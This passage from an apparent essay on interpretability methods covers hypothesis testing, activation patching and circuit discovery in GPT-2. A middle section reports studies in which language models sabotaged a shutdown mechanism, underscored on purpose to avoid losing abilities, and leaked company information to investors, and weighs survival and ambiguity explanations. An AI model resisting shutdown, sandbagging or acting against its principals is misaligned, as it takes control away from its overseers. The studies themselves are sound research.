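If a researcher disables one of the name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found and the model does worse, the result fits the idea that the head copies names, but it also fits nearly every other explanation on which the head contributes to the task. The copying test was more demanding, because an average head promotes the name it attends to in less than 20% of cases. That figure is a rough estimate of $c$, but it is probably too low. The relevant alternatives are other explanations for heads that matter to this task, and such heads may promote names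 more often than most.

Precise numerical predictions are often surprising in this sense. Platt notes that a calculation that agrees with an experiment to five decimal places excludes many alternatives. But he adds that Bohr's and Schrödinger's very different theories of the atom predict the same value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the colours of light hydrogen emits. A surprising success therefore counts against most rivals, but not against any that share the relevant mathematics. A prediction can also be surprising without being precise. Telling three compounds from five doesn't take a fine measurement, and Olah and Jermyn point out that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result.

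What about running more tests? Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and a second experiment, like the first, has probability 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B. If the catch-all also gives the second result a fresh probability of 0.1, both results together raise A to 0.77. But the catch-all is a mixture of theories. Perhaps $c$ was 0.1 because a tenth of the unknown explanations, by weight, predict the first result with certainty and the rest rule it out. The first experiment has then eliminated the rest. If the surviving tenth also predict the second result with certainty, A ends up at 0.26, slightly lower than the 0.30 it had after one test. Ten more prompts of the same kind may therefore add very little, and a different kind of experiment may add a lot. (Anyone who runs many tests and reports the successes must also correct for the number of tests.)

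Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suggest using the network's own behaviour as a source of varied predictions. They recommend looking for unexpected behaviour in edge cases, patterns of breakdown, and other "signatures" of a particular algorithm. Correctly predicting an odd mistake is stronger evidence for an explanation than predicting a right answer, since every serious candidate predicts the right answers.

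Another limitation is that the calculation treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, which Chamberlin's three causes of the Great Lakes were not. Williams and colleagues argue that a network, like an organism, has mechanisms at several levels, and that there is no single true way to divide it into parts. If so, two accounts at different levels may both be right. It is therefore worth checking that an explanation conflicts with A before putting it in the catch-all.

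### Specific models that are probably wrong

It makes sense to write down specific models even while expecting most of them to be wrong, because they predict more than the catch-all does. Suppose the question is whether a game-playing network works by explicit search, meaning that it generates possible moves, evaluates them and picks the best. The catch-all answer, "it does something else", is almost certainly safer because it covers every mechanism except search, but for the same reason it predicts almost nothing about what an experiment would find. The search model predicts, for instance, that the activations should contain traces of moves the network considered and rejected. It may also predict well while being literally false, if the real mechanism resembles search in the respects that matter. Someone who doubts a model can contribute most by proposing a better one.

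A researcher can also hedge by building several models on different assumptions and checking whether they lead to the same prediction. If they do, the prediction is less likely to depend on any one assumption. This works best where training has already constrained the network's behaviour, and less well where the prediction depends on details that differ between the models. The models need to be independent. If five models all assume that attention heads are the right units, their agreement is weak evidence for anything that depends on that assumption.

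Chamberlin described the obvious danger. A researcher with a convenient explanatory model uses it to decide which prompts to try and which activations to plot. After a few months, most of the available data will have been collected because of that model, and the model will look better than it is. Explicit search is an especially tempting model because people already know how search algorithms work.

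Researchers still need models, however. Chamberlin saw reformers try to restrict science to collecting facts, and he thought this drained the life out of research. His solution, which also applies here, was to work with several models, including some that would be inconvenient if true. Keeping priors in mind may be a further safeguard. A researcher who remembers giving A a prior of 0.05, as in the worked example, can spend months deriving predictions from it without coming to believe it.

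Researchers can also claim less. Joshi and colleagues discuss constructive empiricism, the view that a good theory need only be right about what we can observe. On this view, a researcher can use the features found by a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to rewrite activations in terms of a few features) to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. This is reasonable for someone who needs a working tool. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model will behave in an untested situation, because explanations that fit all the existing data can still predict different behavior there.

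### Discovery strategies from the life sciences

Philosophers of biology have studied for decades how scientists discover mechanisms that they could not have listed in advance. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook propose that interpretability researchers borrow the strategies these philosophers describe. Researchers break a behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), locate each function in a part of the system (localisation), and build the system back up from its proposed parts (recomposition). They repeat these steps many times, refining their hypotheses as they go.

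The main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The team generated images that made each neuron respond as strongly as possible, and grouped the neurons in the first five layers into families by what they seemed to detect. One family appeared to detect curves. The team traced its connections back to the input and found that simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm takes a few sentences to describe.

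A rival explanation was that these neurons recognised a limited set of curved objects. The team tested the neurons on artificial images and found that they responded to curves whatever the colour or fill, which counts against that explanation. Then one researcher set the weights of a new network by hand, following the proposed algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is stronger evidence than most explanations have, because a vague or badly mistaken description would be unlikely to yield a working copy. The copy shows that the algorithm can produce the responses, but a different algorithm might also produce them.

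Kästner and Crook consider the objection that we may lack the concepts needed to describe what networks do. They reply that forming new concepts is an ordinary part of science, and that biologists have repeatedly learned to describe unfamiliar systems. This is a good reason not to give up, but it doesn't help a researcher notice that a concept is missing in a particular case when an explanation in familiar terms already fits the data fairly well.

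### Five principles of mechanistic inference

A more recent proposal concentrates on the steps between a result and a claim about mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare interpretability with neuroscience and find that both fields make the same unjustified jumps. They begin by warning that every conclusion depends on how the researcher took the measurements, and then give five principles:

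1. **Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis.** Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method first gave results. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still read off the details of a task from the population of neurons after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them.
2. **Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.** Much of the human visual system carries information about what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of it predicts how the person will classify the object.
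3. **Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.** When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing suffers at once. After permanent damage to the region, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its effect did not reveal what the region itself does.
4. **Distinguish the roles of the parts from their organisation.** Knowing what each component does leaves open how the components depend on one another.
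5. **Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit.** In language models, the algorithm of a circuit can remain fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. This suggests that the algorithm is a better unit than the components.

The third principle fits the lesson about surprise. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation that a component supposedly performs, and to derive from it where an effect should appear and which later quantities should or should not change. Many explanations predict that disabling a head will have some effect, but few predict the whole pattern, including where nothing changes.

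None of the principles produces a hypothesis, though the first and fifth might prompt a researcher to look for one at another level. The paper also reports no trial in which researchers who followed the principles did better than those who did not. Its support comes from past cases, which the authors were free to choose.

One of these cases shows how an experiment can correct the list of hypotheses it started from. While a mouse waits to make a prepared movement, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex are active. The activity might depend on one half alone, both halves might maintain it redundantly, or each half might need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The results suggested a mixture of these possibilities, in which either half can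 maintain the activity alone and can also restore it in the other.

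## Exploring before there is a hypothesis

The experimenters who silenced the mouse's motor cortex started with three hypotheses, but a researcher who has just noticed something odd in a language model may have none. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers this normal. In April 2025 he divided research into four stages: choosing a problem (ideation), gathering information about it (exploration), testing specific hypotheses (understanding) and writing up what survives (distillation). In his experience, junior researchers often get stuck because they think they have reached the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have neither.

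Nanda's rule for prioritising exploratory experiments is to maximise the information gained per unit of time, which usually favours a crude experiment that takes ten minutes over a careful one that takes a week. Researchers at this stage can usually estimate how long an experiment will take, but they struggle to predict how useful it will be. A project might start with "what changes in a language model when developers train it to chat?" and arrive at "does the model store a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn?" An experiment can answer the second question, and finding such a question is often most of the work.

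### From an odd output to a question

It helps to choose one behaviour and find a closely matched case where it is absent. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson (2026) asked language models to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. One model, Kimi K2.5, disclosed this to the investors or otherwise raised the alarm in 65% of runs. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to 0%. This showed that the surveillance material triggered the behaviour, but not why. Such a pair also gives researchers two nearly identical runs whose activations they can compare later.

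The next step is to read the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. This text doesn't always reflect what determined the action, but *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on the same line of work, treats it as a rich source of hypotheses. Aditya and Gerson drew up five possible motives from Kimi's reasoning, including a legal duty to disclose, protection of the investors and ethical objections to surveillance. They also noticed that nobody else was likely to check the email before it went out, which might turn a motive into action. Each idea suggests a change to the prompt or the files that takes minutes to try.

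Researchers need several kinds of plot to explore measurements inside a model, because each kind hides something. They might colour every word of a text by how strongly a feature responds to it, draw a histogram of the same feature over thousands of texts, and look for the directions along which activations vary most. Comparing two models also takes more than one view. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin on what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They took text written by such a model and measured, token by token, how far its predictions differed from those of the base model, the version before that training. The large differences were rare, so an average over all tokens would have hidden them. Most came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait",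 where the model revises an earlier step.

They then let the base model continue from "Wait" and found that it backtracked quite well. The training may therefore mainly teach a model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model do the writing and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Nanda also recommends keeping a running document of striking results, which makes connections between them easier to spot. He warns against moving on to testing as soon as one hypothesis looks plausible, especially while some of those results remain unexplained.

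### Time limits and proxy tasks

Exploration has no natural end, and researchers can spend months on an intellectually satisfying puzzle. Google DeepMind's team, which has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, proposes that researchers explore freely for a period fixed in advance, ideally about two weeks, and ask themselves every few days what the main idea is. At the end, they look for a proxy task, an objective test of whether the insight is real. If they can't find one, they drop the project or give themselves one time-limited extension.

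The proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention, and researchers may choose it after the fact. But the team wants a result that someone outside interpretability would recognise. "This feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent awareness of being tested" is weaker evidence than "adding this direction to the activations makes the model blackmail people more often".

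This advice came out of disappointing work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team learned little about whether the tool was useful. It learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, its prediction that classifiers using a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. The team points out that proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score well on a test full of them but miss strategic deception.

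Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what the "assistant" character in a chat model is. After a month or two of trying things without a clear goal, the researchers found that the direction of greatest variation in their data seemed to correspond to that character. Only then could they think of concrete tests, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to manipulate. A two-week limit might well have ended the project too early. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is nearly always something to find. It also concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. Nobody has compared the two policies directly,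 so the case for two weeks rests on one team's experience. The case for setting some date in advance seems stronger, because a deadline forces a decision that researchers otherwise tend to put off.

### Summary statistics and striking pictures

Olah and Jermyn share the worry about scores but draw a different lesson. Their standard illustration is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. Plotting them reveals differences that these statistics miss: one is a noisy line, one a smooth curve, one a perfect line with a single outlier, and one a vertical stack of points with a single outlier. Researchers in a mature field know what their standard statistics miss, but interpretability researchers usually don't, and they can measure a quantity very carefully without establishing that it tracks the property of interest.

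Olah and Jermyn's own team made this mistake. A sparse autoencoder needs a penalty that keeps most of its features switched off. The team tried a penalty based on tanh, a function that levels off, so the penalty barely increases when an already strongly active feature becomes more active. The summary statistics looked very promising. The researchers realised that these statistics were misleading only when they later inspected the features themselves.

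Olah and Jermyn argue that an observation can be trustworthy without statistics if it has a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. Such a pattern must come from the thing under study, even if nobody understands it yet. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, they were too orderly to be noise and too intricate to be a flaw in the lens. His finding would still be valid if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn see the same quality in the weights that connect the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

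In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt warned against trusting this kind of impression, because a vivid picture makes people feel they understand something whether or not the picture is accurate. Their main example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Many methods for making these maps produced nearly the same map after experimenters reset all the network's parameters, and the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. A picture of a single neuron can also mislead. If a neuron responds to random static, the image a program computes as its ideal input may be a plain grey square.

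Morcos and Leavitt want researchers to turn intuitions into hypotheses that could fail, and they show how to improve one by degrees:

- **Very weak:** neurons that respond selectively to one feature are the foundation of how networks function. No result could refute this.
- **Weak:** if selectivity matters, such neurons should exist. They might exist even if it doesn't.
- **Average:** disabling them should reduce accuracy.
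- **Strong:** disabling neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The two positions are closer than they look. Morcos and Leavitt accept that a picture can suggest a hypothesis, and Olah and Jermyn agree that a saliency map fails their own test because most of its structure comes from the input image. They still disagree about a striking pattern that nobody has yet turned into a prediction. Olah and Jermyn would accept it as a discovery, while Morcos and Leavitt think that merely showing something exists seldom tells us much about how a network works.

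An observation satisfies both sides if its structure can't have come from the input or the method, and if it led to a prediction that could have failed. The curve detectors qualify, since their weights are regular and a hand-built copy of the algorithm behaved much like the original. So do some features that Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across while using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up. These features activated depending on whether the model knew facts about the person or thing in the text. If they record familiarity, then strengthening or weakening them should change whether the model claims to know something. When they were changed, the model invented answers where it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or declined to answer easy questions. Google DeepMind notes that many directions would disrupt a model's refusals if one searched for them, but these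 features were found without reference to refusals.

DeepDream images, which a program makes by exaggerating whatever a network detects in a picture, pass only Olah and Jermyn's test. They are too elaborate to be noise, but researchers can't predict the result of any experiment from the images alone.

### Why some models resisted shutdown

Exploration can also keep a researcher from searching for the wrong thing. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models maths problems to solve from a command line. The models called a program to get each problem and had to submit all their answers at the end. Partway through, they saw a message that the next call would shut the machine down, so a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism.

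This looked like a drive to survive, and someone might reasonably have begun looking for one in the activations. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda first tried to find out whether that was the right behaviour to explain, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* There were at least four candidates. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), list the first three, and the fourth emerged from the models' reasoning:

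- The model values its own survival.
- Training has taught it to complete tasks at all costs.
- Its instructions conflict, and nothing in them settles which has priority.
- It treats the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setup. When they had asked it in advance to allow a shutdown and it didn't, its reasoning always mentioned a need to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also mentioned that the notice might be part of the real challenge, compared with 33% of failures without the advance request.

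They then changed the setup a little at a time, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version of the test | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance request to allow any shutdown | 84% |
| Clarification that allowing shutdown overrides all other instructions | 100% |
| The same clarification, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
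| No clarification, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%.

The 7% makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate call for the next problem as a failure, even an attempt to submit the answers early. In some runs the model had made no call at all, apparently believing that this was how to accept the shutdown. The clarified prompt also told it to keep calling the program, so part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from removing that misunderstanding.

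The last row is the best evidence against a survival drive. A model that wanted to keep running would want to just as much after finishing its maths. The threat to wipe the model is less informative than it sounds, because it was added to an instruction that had already raised compliance to 100%. A model with a mild preference for survival could still obey such an explicit order. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test.

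The results distinguish less clearly between the second and third accounts, because a model with a strong habit of finishing tasks might exploit any ambiguity in its instructions to keep working, and would also comply once the ambiguity was gone. Palisade's researchers agree that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour, and say they never claimed a general survival motive.

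### Replications and a remaining dispute

In BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a participant in a one-week project reran Palisade's code on o4-mini, with 100 runs per condition. The model sabotaged the shutdown in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With Google DeepMind's clarified prompts, it did so in none of the 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

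Palisade found that its own clarifications reduced other models' resistance to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's. Some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even when told that shutdown had priority. Google DeepMind suggests that these models may tend to treat a shutdown script as a coding puzzle, but it couldn't examine their internals to check. The explanation for Gemini's behaviour may therefore not apply to every model that behaves the same way.

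In the discussion under the original study, one critic argued that ambiguity is the wrong explanation. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off, so a capable system should tend to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, an idea called instrumental convergence. The critic thought the model followed this logic and that a clear instruction merely outweighed it. The reply distinguished a narrow form, in which a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself across many situations. The results fit the narrow form, and the study gives no further evidence for the general one.

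Much of the remaining disagreement is about control. If developers can reliably state a model's goals and limits in plain language, narrow resistance is a manageable problem. The critic expects such instructions to stop working as developers train models on longer tasks, because nobody can write one for every harmful shortcut. The compliance rates of three models in one test can't settle whether the critic is right.

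### How far prompt changes can be trusted

A change to a prompt often alters more than the researcher intended. Gerson and Aditya studied a test in which a document warned that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would lose some of its abilities instead of being deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly everything right. Its reasoning suggested that it took the document to mean the user wanted a low score. Two rewrites that clarified the user's intent cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. But one also labelled the passage about consequences as something for models to ignore. A model that cared about the consequences might have obeyed that label, so this rewrite does not cleanly separate confusion from self-preservation. The other rewrite is better evidence because it stated that the policy still applied.

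A behaviour may also have several causes at once. In the investor email case, Aditya and Gerson found that removing the ethically troubling content lowered Kimi's rate only from 65% to 35%. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several possible motives together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% after they had removed other motives, a small effect that they would have missed by changing one thing at a time.

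The most systematic work on this problem comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, randomly varied 12 factors in 11 test settings, with 23 models and over 600,000 runs. They modelled the probability that a model does something its users would disapprove of as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + c_1 + \dots + c_{12})}},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the setting, and each $c_i$ is the contribution of one factor. A contribution of $\ln 2$ doubles the odds, which turns 1% into about 2%, or 33% into 50%. Six of the factors were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as a threat to replace it. The other six included the date and the wording of general instructions. Each group explained about half of the changes in behaviour, though AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*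 acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have given a different split.

Telling models not to act in ways that humans would disapprove of had one of the largest effects. This means that explicit instructions can suppress bad behaviour whatever its original cause. In the shutdown study, a drop in bad behaviour after a clarification is therefore not very surprising under any of the rival explanations, and is weak evidence that ambiguity in particular was the cause.

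Järviniemi and colleagues also describe how exploration can bias later measurements. Suppose a researcher threatens a model with replacement, sees no misbehaviour, adjusts the scenario until some appears, and then removes the threat. The rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat never mattered, because the researcher tuned every other detail to produce misbehaviour with the threat present. To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tuned their scenarios on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. A researcher who has already tuned a single prompt can also reduce it by writing new scenarios before measuring the effect of any change.

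## Finding where in the network a behaviour is computed

Once a behaviour has held up on new prompts, researchers can try to localise it. They start with a matched pair of prompts, which exploration tends to produce. They then copy activations from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and measure how much of the difference in output each activation accounts for.

### Patching one pair of prompts

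The task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small is still the standard example, because Wang and colleagues worked out its circuit by hand. Let $x$ be the original prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Let $x'$ be a counterfactual prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Activation patching tests an attention head as follows:

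1. Run the model on $x$ and record a metric $M(x)$, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run it on $x'$, record $M(x')$ for the same two names, and save the head's output $a'$.
3. Run it on $x$ again, but overwrite the head's output $a$ with $a'$, let the later layers compute as usual, and record the new metric $M(x;\, a \to a')$.
4. Divide the change by the whole gap between the two prompts:

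$$\text{effect} = \frac{M(x) - M(x;\, a \to a')}{M(x) - M(x')}.$$

If the metric is 3.5 on the original prompt, 0 on the counterfactual and 3.2 after the patch, the effect is 0.3/3.5, or about 9% of the gap. An effect of 1 means the patch removes all of the model's preference for "Mary", and a negative effect means the head was pushing towards the wrong name.

Researchers average scores over many pairs, and pairs with a near-zero denominator can distort the average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, scored circuits on a similar scale, where 0 is a perfect match. For one sentence pair, a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.27, and a larger circuit had an error of about 80. Such extreme scores usually came from pairs on which the full model's metric hardly changed, so the formula divided by almost zero. Averaging the numerator and the denominator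 separately before dividing avoids most of this distortion.

### Removing a signal and restoring it

A researcher can also patch in the other direction, by running the counterfactual prompt, inserting the head's output from the original run, and measuring how much of the preference for "Mary" returns. This is called denoising, and replacing an original value with a counterfactual one is called noising.

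The two directions can give very different results. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, applied both to every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompt pairs. Replacing the output of head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), one of the name movers, lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranks it twelfth of 144. Restoring the same head raised the difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did.

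Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one does under denoising. This makes sense because the counterfactual sentence contains neither Mary nor John. Restoring the signal that "John" has occurred twice doesn't help later heads, because there is no "Mary" for them to copy. A name mover's output contains the answer, so restoring it can raise the metric on its own. Noising is usually the default, but running only one direction will probably miss a class of heads.

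### The choice of counterfactual, position and unit

The counterfactual prompt determines what the experiment tests. If the two names are swapped, one name is still repeated, so the patch doesn't remove the information that a repetition has occurred. Wang and colleagues therefore used three unrelated names, although this changes the prompt more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that with swapped names, all four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, would drop out of the top 26 under noising. With unrelated names, one of these heads ranks second.

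Close counterfactuals, in which the two prompts differ by one word, test a narrower question but give more consistent results. With swapped names, noising and denoising rank the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With unrelated names the correlation is 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it is 0.15.

A head runs at every token, so patching it everywhere at once can show that it contributes, but not at which token. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and name movers at the last word, so patching either at the wrong token shows no effect. Patching by position also requires the two prompts to line up token by token. If "John" is the tenth token in one and the eleventh in the other, the patch mixes up grammatical roles.

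A search can test whole layers, attention heads, MLP layers, neurons, or edges between two components. Testing larger units takes fewer runs, but a large effect in a layer could come from any head in it, and two heads with opposite effects can cancel each other out.

### From coarse to fine

A sensible search starts with large units and subdivides only those that affect the behaviour. For a 14-token prompt in GPT-2 small, patching the residual stream at each position after each of the 12 layers takes 168 runs. If the effect changes sharply across four layers, testing each head in those layers takes another 48 runs. Testing every edge would take about 32,000 runs.

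Wang and colleagues moved from testing heads to testing connections with a method they call path patching, which changes what a head sends to one chosen destination but not what it sends to other heads. Patching the direct paths to the output from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops, and they called these heads the name movers. They then looked for earlier heads that affected where the name movers attended, and found the S-inhibition heads. Repeating this step led them back to the heads that detect the repeated name.

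It is tempting to go faster by halving. Patch half the edges, keep whichever half changes the answer, and halve again. If a single edge were responsible, this would find it among 32,000 in about 15 tests. But halving relies on the effect of a set being roughly the sum of the effects of its parts, and in GPT-2 it isn't. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the published circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads lower the difference by 1.44 if one patches them while the circuit is intact, and raise it by 1.08 if one patches them after the circuit is gone. For two sets $A$ and $B$, the correct sum includes an interaction term:

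$$\text{effect}(A \cup B) = \text{effect}(A) + \text{effect}(B) + I(A, B).$$

Here this is $4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52$, which gives 3.68 up to rounding. Larger collections have a separate interaction term for every group of two or more components, and 26 heads form about 67 million such groups. A halving search can therefore discard a half that contains essential heads, because their effect appears only in combination with heads in the other half. (Halving does work for finding quasi-minimal circuits, which need only one breaking point.)

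### Four automated searches

Finding the smallest working circuit is NP-hard in general, so practical searches take shortcuts. The best known is still ACDC, whose greedy removal of edges works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$, and order the edges from the output back to the input.
2. Replace the signal on the next edge $e$ with its value from the counterfactual run.
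3. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence $D$, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. Delete the edge for good if $D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$, and otherwise keep it. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

The threshold $\tau$ controls the size of the circuit. Because step 4 compares each circuit only with the previous one, many small losses can add up to a large one.

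ACDC still compares well on Greater-Than, the task about the war that began in 1517, where it kept 68 edges. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces a method that is better than ACDC at recovering the published circuit for the name task but does worse on Greater-Than.

Attribution patching avoids testing the edges separately. It uses the gradient of the metric, which gives the rate at which $M$ changes with each activation, and assumes that this rate stays constant all the way from $a$ to $a'$:

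$$M(x;\, a \to a') - M(x) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

A single backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the gradients for every activation. According to Wu and colleagues, the version for edges, called edge attribution patching (EAP), requires two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

Attribution patching's linearity assumption fails when the metric levels off. Suppose $M = \min(a, 1)$, with $a = 2$ in the original run and $a' = 0$ in the counterfactual. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ lowers $M$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

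EAP-IG, short for EAP with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over $m$ inputs between the two prompts:

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}, \qquad x^{(k)} = x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x').$$

The inputs here are lists of numbers that represent the tokens, so a point halfway between "Mary" and "Alice" exists even though no word corresponds to it. If the activation moves steadily from 0 to 2, five steps put it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at two of these points and 0 at the others, so the estimated loss is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, close to the true loss of 1. Five steps is a common setting, for example in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026).

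However, activations often move unevenly, so Wu and colleagues weight the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves during that step. In most of the comparisons they show, the resulting circuits varied less from one sample of prompts to another than EAP-IG's circuits did. In the rest, they varied about as much.

Learned masks, which Bhaskar and colleagues used for edge pruning in 2024, turn the choice of a circuit into a training problem. Each edge $e$ gets a number $\alpha_e$ between 0 and 1 and passes on the mixture $\alpha_e a_e + (1 - \alpha_e) a'_e$. Gradient descent then adjusts all of these numbers together, while the model's own parameters stay fixed, to minimise

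$$\text{mismatch with the full model} + \lambda \sum_e \alpha_e.$$

The penalty pushes unnecessary edges towards their counterfactual values, and the researcher then rounds each $\alpha_e$ to 0 or 1. Actual implementations use more elaborate penalties. Unlike the gradient scores, this method tests edges in combination. But *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that such training can be unstable and sensitive to its settings, and that each circuit size requires a new mask.

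The costs differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The table assumes 32,000 edges and 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge separately | 64 million | none |
| ACDC | 32 million | none |
| EAP | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | about 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Learned mask, 5,000 steps of one pair each | about 10,000 | 5,000 |

The figure for separate patching uses a formula from *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), which counts two passes per edge per pair. Saving and reusing the original run would nearly halve the figure. ACDC can use fewer prompts, but each of its tests depends on the previous decisions, so a researcher can't run them all at once.

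The compute-intensive methods are practical for heads, because there are far fewer heads than edges or neurons. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) used exact patching on every head of Llama-3.1-8B, which took 97 minutes on their slowest task. Exact patching took seconds to minutes on GPT-2 small and a model with 1.7 billion parameters. It makes sense to use exact patching for heads and save the approximations for edges and neurons.

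### When two heads can do the same job

All of these methods can go wrong when components are redundant. Suppose two heads have activations $A$ and $B$, both 1 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual. The output might be $\min(1, A + B)$ if either head is enough for the behaviour, or $A \times B$ if both are needed. The table shows the effect each test assigns to a single head, and its last row shows the true effect of removing both.

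| Test | Either head is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head (noising) | 0 | 1 |
| Restore one head (denoising) | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, many steps | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove both heads | 1 | 1 |

In the left-hand column, removing either head alone changes nothing, so a ranking by noising puts both at the bottom. Greedy removal is wrong in a different way. If it tests $A$ first, it deletes $A$ because the output is unaffected, then keeps $B$ because $B$ no longer has a substitute. In the opposite order it keeps $A$. The resulting circuit works, but it includes only the head tested last and doesn't show that there was another. EAP-IG gives both heads some credit, but it can't distinguish two heads that substitute for each other from two that work together.

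The backup heads in the name task are a real example. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Wang and colleagues found the backups only because they remeasured the heads' effects after disabling the name movers.

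Gong and colleagues turned this into a general procedure. For each remaining head $u$ and a set $S$ of heads already known to matter, they compute

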